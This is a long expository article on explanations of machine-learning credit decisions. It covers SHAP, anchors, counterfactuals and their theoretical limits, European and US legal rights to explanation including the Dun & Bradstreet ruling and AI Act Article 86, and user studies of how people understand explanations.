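Suppose a credit score is 2 × (years at current address) + 5 × (number of savings accounts), and an applicant has 10 years and one account. The gradient is 2 for years and 5 for accounts, so by that measure the number of accounts is more important. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 20 for years and 5 for accounts, which makes years at the address more important.

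Both explanations are correct, but they serve different purposes. The gradient shows an applicant what to change, since one more account adds more points than one more year, and the products show where the applicant's 25 points came from. The proposed test favours methods that show what to change, so it isn't a neutral measure of quality.

The eight methods share a formula but can explain different things, because the choice of neighbourhood and loss determines which question a method answers. Some of the disagreement between methods that practitioners report probably comes from this difference and is harmless. The formula is still useful because it makes each method's question explicit.

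### Which models an explanation rules out

Applicants who receive an explanation often want to draw conclusions about other cases, such as their own application next year. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines when such conclusions are justified. It starts with the set of all functions that the user considers possible. The prediction for an input x rules out every function that gives a different output for x, and the explanation may rule out more. An explanation is informative if there is some chance that, on a random sample of inputs, the remaining functions can no longer produce every pattern of outputs that was possible before.

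Suppose applicant (1,0,0) knows only that the lender's model outputs yes or no based on three yes/no features. There are eight types of applicant, and each could get either output, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

| What the applicant knows | Rules still possible |
|---|---|
| Only the three features | 256 |
| The refusal | 128 |
| The refusal, and that low debt would have led to approval | 64 |
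| The refusal, and a perfectly precise anchor, "high debt and no account" | 64 |
| The refusal and the Shapley values | 1 |

An applicant who knows that the Shapley values are exact and count all eight types equally can work out the whole model from them. The values add up to −3/8, so the model approves three of the eight types. Of the 35 rules that approve three types and refuse this applicant's, only the lender's gives income a share of 5/24.

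This doesn't carry over to richer models. For tabular data with continuous features, Günther and colleagues prove the following results.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | A function whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate, or a polynomial with limited degree and coefficients |
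| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision between 0 and 1 | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth, or a function that changes at a limited rate, if the user also gets the counterfactual's score |

The proof for SHAP uses the version that fills in unknown features independently. For an applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £5,000, this version calculates the Shapley values from the model's average output and its outputs for people who share at least one of those exact values, such as everyone earning exactly £30,000. If incomes and debts vary continuously, a random sample of other people will almost certainly contain nobody who matches either figure exactly. A deep enough tree can put each person in the sample in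 a tiny region of their own and give them any output, with its outputs elsewhere set to keep the average and the Shapley values unchanged. The explanation is therefore compatible with any pattern of decisions for the people in the sample.

A tree of limited depth can't do this indefinitely. With depth K it has at most 2ᴷ end points, and once the sample occupies them all, none are left to adjust to produce the required Shapley values.

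Even for a very complex model, an anchor with a precision of exactly 1 guarantees the output for a whole region. The closest possible counterfactual does too, because every input nearer to x must have the same output as x. But the usual algorithms estimate an anchor's precision from samples and find counterfactuals by heuristic search, so users rarely get either guarantee.

These results concern what an explanation rules out with certainty. A user may reasonably think that a model full of tiny exceptions is unlikely, but the framework does not count an explanation as informative if it makes something improbable without ruling it out. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still help with debugging and exploring data. They are more worried about legal and safety-critical uses, where people expect to rely on what an explanation implies.

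Their positive results are also modest, because an explanation counts as informative if it restricts the model in even a very small region around x, and that region may not include any case the user wants to know about.

### Why an attribution may not show the direction of an effect

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a related result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and linear if its attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, such methods can fail to do better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves.

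For example, suppose two lenders score applicants on income alone. Incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on some scale, and one applicant has an income of 3/4. The first lender's score equals income. The second lender's score is 1/4 for incomes below 1/2, and 3/2 minus income for the rest. Both models give this applicant a score of 3/4, and both have an average score of 1/2. If the features' shares have to add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, income gets a share of 1/4 in both models. But a small pay rise would increase the applicant's score with the first lender and reduce it with the second.

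The theorem treats the user as testing whether a model has a certain behaviour. The test has one success rate for detecting the behaviour when it is present and another for ruling it out when it is absent. In the worst case over the possible models, the two rates add up to at most 1, which is what a coin toss achieves. SHAP values alone therefore can't guarantee anything better, though the theorem doesn't imply that they mislead users about every model.

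The theorem starts from methods that satisfy both requirements and concerns what users can learn from them. It would hold even if everyone used SHAP and no two explanations ever disagreed. Later accounts sometimes misstate it. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

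The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In the example, it would be 1 for the first lender and −1 for the second, which correctly shows the effect of a very small pay rise. Günther and colleagues' result limits what the applicant can conclude about a larger rise.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. A loan applicant, for example, can find out how a £1,000 pay rise would affect the decision by submitting one altered application, if the lender allows it.

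### Building a general picture from many explanations

If one explanation reveals little, a user might collect many and look for patterns. A common summary is the average size of each feature's SHAP value. For the lender's eight applicants, the average is 3/8 for income and 1/8 each for low debt and an account, which correctly shows that income matters most.

However, another rule has the same averages. It approves anyone who has a stable income or has both low debt and an account. The two rules disagree about applicants (1,0,0) and (0,1,1), a quarter of all the types. The Shapley values for one refusal were enough to identify the lender's rule, but the averages over all eight applicants can't distinguish it from this one.

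Keeping the individual explanations avoids that loss, as SpRAy does by clustering heat maps. But Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as the regions don't overlap). A sufficiently flexible model can match each explanation by adjusting its outputs in a very small part of the input space, which leaves its outputs everywhere else unconstrained.

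Pooled explanations can still suggest hypotheses. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* compares neural networks that predict how people choose between gambles. The researchers computed SHAP values for the difference between two networks' predictions, one trained on an earlier dataset and the other on a newer one with more than 13,000 gambles. Individual explanations were hard to interpret, so the researchers looked for patterns across all of them. In their wider analysis, they found that people in the newer dataset chose closer to fifty-fifty even when one gamble was clearly better, which suggested noisier decisions. They tested this separately by building that noise into a model trained on laboratory data. The conclusion is convincing because this model predicted the newer choices better than other models that hadn't been trained on them.

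A pattern in the explanations may also reflect the model more than the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews evidence that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals can all give importance to features with no statistical link to the outcome. Suppose a lender records all the money entering an applicant's account, including transfers from their own savings. A good model might subtract the transfers to recover the applicant's true income, even if the size of the transfers has nothing to do with repayment. An explanation that gives weight to the transfers would describe the model correctly, but a user would be wrong to conclude from it that people with large transfers are worse borrowers.

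### Finding the features that settle a decision

Scores for single cases can also be combined into a score for the whole model. For each applicant, the precision of an anchor that fixes a few features measures how well those features determine the decision. The global score is the average of this precision over all applicants.

| Features known | Score for applicant (1,0,0) | Average over all applicants |
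|---|---|---|
| None | 5/8 | 17/32 |
| Income | 1/4 | 13/16 |
| Income and debt | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Learning that applicant (1,0,0) has a stable income makes the refusal harder to predict, so the score falls from 5/8 to 1/4. The average score across applicants, however, never falls when we add a feature. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that this holds in general, and that it makes the global problem much easier to compute.

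To find a set of features that scores at least 60% and contains nothing unnecessary, a simple algorithm starts with all the features and removes them one at a time until any further removal would take the score below 60%. This works for the average score, because removing several features lowers it at least as much as removing one of them. For a single applicant, the algorithm can stop too early, because removing another feature may raise the score again. For applicant (1,0,0), income alone scores below 60%, but the empty set passes.

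Finding such a set for one outcome is NP-hard even for a decision tree, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. Bassan and colleagues show that the global version takes polynomial time for trees if the features are independent. It also takes polynomial time for any model that is quick to run, including neural networks, if the average covers a fixed dataset. For neural networks and large collections of trees, the local version remains NP-hard even with a fixed dataset.

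The gap is wider for finding the smallest set. With independent features and a fixed dataset, a similar algorithm that adds features one at a time finds a global set whose size is within a guaranteed factor of the smallest. For a single outcome, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any such factor unless P = NP, even if the dataset contains only one case.

A question about the whole model can, surprisingly, be easier to answer than one about a single output, but the global answer also contains less information. The answer "Income and debt, 7/8" doesn't identify which applicants the lender approves, and those two features don't determine the decision for applicants with a stable income and high debt.

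Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object that a fixed dataset covers only a tiny part of the input space, so a set of features chosen using it may miss how the model works. Their algorithm instead queries the black box on new inputs and, with high probability, finds a set of limited size whose score is close to the best possible. It can also detect features that matter only in combination, which a method that adds one feature at a time may never select.

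Koriche and Bounia tested their algorithm on neural networks trained on nine datasets with 8 to 20 features, looking for sets of one to five features. It found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for one-at-a-time selection. But the simpler method's misses were small, and it took a fraction of a second. The new algorithm took between 4 and 41 minutes to find sets of five on the datasets for which the paper's main text gives times.

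For a network trained on the COMPAS data, the best three tests were whether the person was over 31, had more than two prior offences, and was under 25. Two people with the same answers would get the same prediction about 86% of the time. But the algorithm assumes that features are independent, so the 86% average includes impossible people who are both over 31 and under 25. Koriche and Bounia acknowledge that the assumption misses dependencies in real data.

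### When the model is known to be simple

A natural reply to the negative results is that real models aren't arbitrary functions. If users know how smooth or how large a model is, they can learn something reliable about other cases from an explanation.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score above 0, and guarantees that an extra £1,000 of income never changes the score by more than 0.1. A refused applicant learns that an income of £45,000 would have given them a score of 0.2. They can then be sure that any income above £43,000 and below £47,000 would also have got them the loan. Without the guarantee, they could conclude from this counterfactual only that £45,000 would have been enough.

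Günther and colleagues informally conjecture that only simple models have useful explanations for every input. This seems close to Rudin's view that lenders should use readable models in the first place, which will sometimes be the better solution. On Han and colleagues' home-equity data, the neural networks classified 75% of test cases correctly, and a logistic regression classified 74% correctly.

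But a model can be simple in this mathematical sense and still be unreadable. A neural network with a guaranteed limit on how fast its output changes may have millions of parameters, and a tree of depth 20 can have over a million leaves. For models like these, an explanation together with the limit gives users information they couldn't get by reading the model. The benefit shrinks as the limit loosens. For the tree of depth 20, the proof that SHAP is informative relies on a sample of about a million inputs.

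Someone also has to verify the limit. A regulator who can only query the lender's model could disprove the guarantee by finding two applicants whose scores differ by more than it allows. But no finite number of queries can prove the guarantee for a model with continuous features, so the regulator would need to inspect the model's internals or trust the lender.

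## Which explanation people and laws ask for

A refused loan applicant usually gets the explanation the law requires, and laws differ on whether it must cover the decision or the system behind it. American credit law requires only the reasons for the individual refusal. European data protection law refers to the "logic involved" in the system, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether that covers individual decisions.

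### Two readings of European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In most cases where it allows such decisions, Article 22 gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An explicit right to an explanation of the decision appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the regulation but isn't binding.

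In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi separated explanations of "system functionality", such as a model's general criteria, from explanations of "specific decisions". They argued that the regulation's binding articles required only the first kind. Guidotti and colleagues drew a similar distinction a year later.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also questioned the distinction, because anyone who knows how a deterministic system works and what data it received can determine why it gave its output.

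That is true of the lender's full rule, which shows applicant (1,0,0) exactly why the lender refused them, but not of an approximation. If the lender explained its system with rule A (approve anyone with a stable income), this applicant would be more confused than before.

### What the Court of Justice decided

The question reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

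An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received enough information, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done its duty. CK challenged that decision in another court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. According to the expert, this included the data the agency had processed, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

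The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. But a company can't refuse to explain a result because its system is complicated.

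This largely resolves the 2017 dispute against Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. The CJEU found the right in Article 15(1)(h) itself and used the recital only to interpret it. It described a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result, so a general description of the system is not enough. The right is meant to let people contest a decision, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons for it.

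The words "actually applied" also matter for the choice of method, because they seem to require faithfulness and not only fidelity. The debit card rule matches the lender's decision for every real applicant, but it isn't the procedure the lender applied. However, the judgment doesn't provide a test for telling a faithful explanation from one that only matches the decisions.

The Court suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. But the Court only said that a national court "could" accept this, and the person must still be able to understand which data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must also understand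 how the company used the data, though the release isn't binding.

Companies can't refuse an explanation merely by claiming a trade secret. If they think the information contains a trade secret or other people's personal data, they must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law doesn't allow this. A judge or regulator with the protected information is better able than an applicant to notice a flattering but false explanation.

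### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of what part the AI system played in the decision and what the decision was mainly based on. The request goes to the deployer, the organisation that used the system, which would be the lender here. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring, and must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

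Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A commentary by the research programme AlgoSoc concludes that it matters only when a person has no right to an explanation under the GDPR. It is therefore most useful when a human makes the final decision. A loan applicant refused by software alone can use the GDPR, but if a loan officer considers the software's recommendation and then refuses them, the GDPR right may not apply and Article 86 could. *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (2025), a law journal article, treats as unsettled how the two provisions relate, including whether Article 86 covers both fully and partly automated decisions.

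The European consumer organisation BEUC, which had called for the new right, wants it to have the same purpose as the right in the GDPR. BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. A lender that said only "we used an AI system, and your debt was a main element" would probably not meet that standard.

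Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but as of December 2026 it is hard to say whether anyone can use it yet. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave that August date as the starting date. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed parts of the Act. It moved the requirements for the systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027 but kept the general starting date, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, and the Omnibus did not amend it.

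But an applicant may have trouble relying on Article 86 before December 2027. The Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system in Annex III legally counts as high-risk until then. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

The second obstacle, which is harder to get around, is Article 111(2), as amended by the European Parliament and Council. If a high-risk system is already on the market before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to its operator only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts every private lender's current system for now, and would still exempt an unchanged system after December 2027. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems stay the same. Until a court or the European Commission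 clarifies the article, an applicant refused by software would be wiser to rely on the GDPR.

### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, are narrower and more concrete. An American lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they have a right to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the minimum score isn't enough. According to the official commentary on the rule, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Under the commentary, lenders may also name a factor, such as "length of residence," without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

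None of this requires lenders to explain how the model works in general, so a lender could comply fully without telling applicants anything about how the model treats other people.

The commentary lets a lender that uses a scoring system choose the reasons in either of two ways. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Two lenders with the same model could therefore lawfully give the same person different reasons. Shapley values also depend on whether one compares the applicant with the average applicant or with an approved one.

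### What the refused applicant would learn

Suppose applicant (1,0,0), who has a stable income but high debt and no account with the lender, asks why the lender refused them.

Different global surrogates could give this applicant different explanations. Rule A would approve them, so it gives no reason for the refusal. Rule B requires a stable income and low debt, so it suggests paying off their debts but doesn't show that an account would have been enough. Rule D approves anyone with at least two of the three features, so it correctly shows that either low debt or an account would get them the loan. All three rules have the same fidelity, so the applicant couldn't use fidelity to choose between them.

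Shapley values measured against the average applicant would show them that their income counted in their favour, and that their debt and missing account counted equally against them. But they could easily conclude that they need to fix both problems, because the list doesn't show that fixing either one would be enough.

The applicant would have got the loan with either low debt or an account. These two counterfactuals are the most useful answer for someone who wants to reapply, but they leave out income, which the lender also used.

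No court has ruled on explanations quite like these, so the table gives the most likely reading of each rule.

| Explanation | GDPR | Article 86, where it applies | US notice of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | No, the lender did not apply this rule | No | No, it gives no reason for refusal |
| Shapley values | Doubtful without an explanation in words | Partly, they identify the main elements | Yes, once the lender names debt and the missing account |
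| Only the counterfactual about debt | Doubtful, it leaves out the account | Partly | No, it leaves out a principal reason |
| Both counterfactuals | Probably, with a list of the data used | Yes, with a description of the system's role | Yes, if the lender states them as reasons |

The lender's full rule would do better under the GDPR than any of these, because it is short, it is the procedure the lender actually applied, and the applicant can use it to work out what would have changed the result. A lender with a readable model could easily give this answer, but one using thousands of small decision trees has no rule that short and has to choose among partial explanations.

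### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to rank the partial explanations. They searched 30 surveys covering more than 100 algorithms and kept ten widely cited methods that work on any model. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. They took their first estimates from ChatGPT and revised all of them after reviewing the literature.

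A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each part of the Act requires. The Act itself separates the two kinds of explanation by audience:

- Article 11 requires technical documentation, for which the team considers only methods that can explain the whole model in advance.
- Articles 13 and 14 cover information and oversight for the organisations that use a system, for which either kind can help.
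- Article 86 gives affected people an explanation afterwards, for which the team considers only methods that can explain a single output.

A partial dependence plot therefore can't count towards Article 86, and LIME, anchors and counterfactuals can't count towards Article 11.

The final score is an average over the groups of properties, with mandatory properties weighted at 1, preferable ones at 0.75 and partly required ones at 0.5. For Article 86, SHAP scores 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for sparsity (using few features), for an average of 0.80. The paper lists only the top three methods for each article, but the other methods' scores can be calculated from its ratings and formula.

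| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Sparsity | Overall, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules guided by SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM (minimal features present or absent) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (several counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| ICE plots | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
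| RuleFit (weighted rules from many trees) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Surrogate decision trees | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for the other two parts of the Act, followed both times by RuleSHAP and partial dependence plots. Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 didn't alter the rankings. But this test didn't vary the 1-to-5 ratings, which are more questionable than the weights. Sovrano and colleagues say the scores show potential but don't prove compliance.

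The stability rating alone decides first place. DiCE gets the lowest possible mark because it can return different counterfactuals each time it runs. With SHAP's mark of 4, its overall score would also be 0.80. But the low mark is hard to interpret. If one run for applicant (1,0,0) returns a counterfactual with less debt and another returns one with a new account, both are right, and showing several counterfactuals would solve most of the problem. SHAP's perfect mark for faithfulness also looks generous, since some versions assign importance to a debit card that the model doesn't use.

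The ranking also doesn't measure how well an explanation serves the person who asked for it. The CJEU suggested telling people what would have changed the result, which counterfactuals do directly and SHAP values may not. SHAP could still be the better choice for an American notice, which needs a short list of factors.

### What people understand afterwards

Explanations of a whole model can help people predict its outputs. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated flat prices with the help of a model. People who could see how a model with few features worked were better at predicting its outputs, but they were no better at following it when that would have improved their estimates. Seeing its workings also made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they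 had too much information to take in.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds of explanation more directly in *Explaining Models*. About 160 people judged the fairness of reoffending predictions after seeing one of four types of explanation, two about the whole model and two about the individual case. The best type depended on the fairness problem. Explanations of the individual case better exposed unfair treatment of particular defendants, for instance by showing that a different race would have changed the prediction.

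An explanation of a whole model can reveal rules that an explanation of one person's result would not. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) explained to 30 people an Austrian algorithm for predicting job-seekers' chances of employment. The algorithm, which never went into regular use, counted care obligations only for women. A man who received the reasons for his own score would have had no cause to learn this.

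The participants received the same information through annotated slides, a conversation or an interactive version. Afterwards they could discuss whether the algorithm was fair, though the depth of their arguments varied with how well they understood it. Schmude and colleagues did not test an explanation of a single output, so their interviews can't show which kind of explanation works better.

Explanations of single outputs help less reliably with prediction. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked students to predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. They tested five methods on text and tabular data and found clear benefits in only two cases. LIME helped with tabular data, and explanations based on typical examples helped students predict how the output would change when the input did. Students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much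 the explanations helped, so asking applicants if they are satisfied with an explanation is a poor way to test it.

People may also overestimate how much they have learned. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, with 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers online. The participants, who had no technical background, saw SHAP explanations of single predictions and had to work out for themselves how the model worked in general. They became less confident in their understanding once the researchers tested it. Psychologists call this kind of overestimation an illusion of explanatory depth. It also occurs with everyday objects such as zips, which people think they understand until someone asks how they work.

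The participants faced a difficult task, because even exact explanations of many single outputs may not be enough to work out how a flexible model treats other cases. A lender that gives an applicant a list of SHAP values should therefore say that the list applies only to that application. Otherwise the applicant may give confident but wrong advice to a friend who applies to the same lender.

An explanation can also make people trust a prediction too much. *Unifying VXAI* cites evidence that people accept a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation. This gives lenders an incentive to offer explanations that persuade applicants to accept a refusal, which may be cheaper to produce than explanations that help applicants contest it.

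There is less evidence on users than the number of published methods suggests. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán et al., 2025) examined 274 healthcare papers that had passed a first screening for user studies. Of these, 84 had no evaluation with users, another 39 did not evaluate the explanation, and another 18 used participants without the relevant knowledge, such as people with no medical training judging breast cancer predictions. Only 82 papers met all the criteria.

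### What practitioners use

People who produce explanations seem to think little about the law. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, only three (8.8%) named regulatory compliance as a goal. The most common goals were understanding patterns in data and increasing trust, each named by 58.8% of respondents.

Feature attribution was the most popular type of method, used by 70.6% of participants, but they named 16 different techniques for it. More than half chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1% because it was popular. Only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research.

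Of the 34 respondents, 44.1% also said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same share had difficulty explaining the results to end users. Four had run a user study. Even so, about three-quarters said the methods had helped at least moderately. The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Their satisfaction is also weak evidence that the explanations were correct, since many didn't know how to check them.
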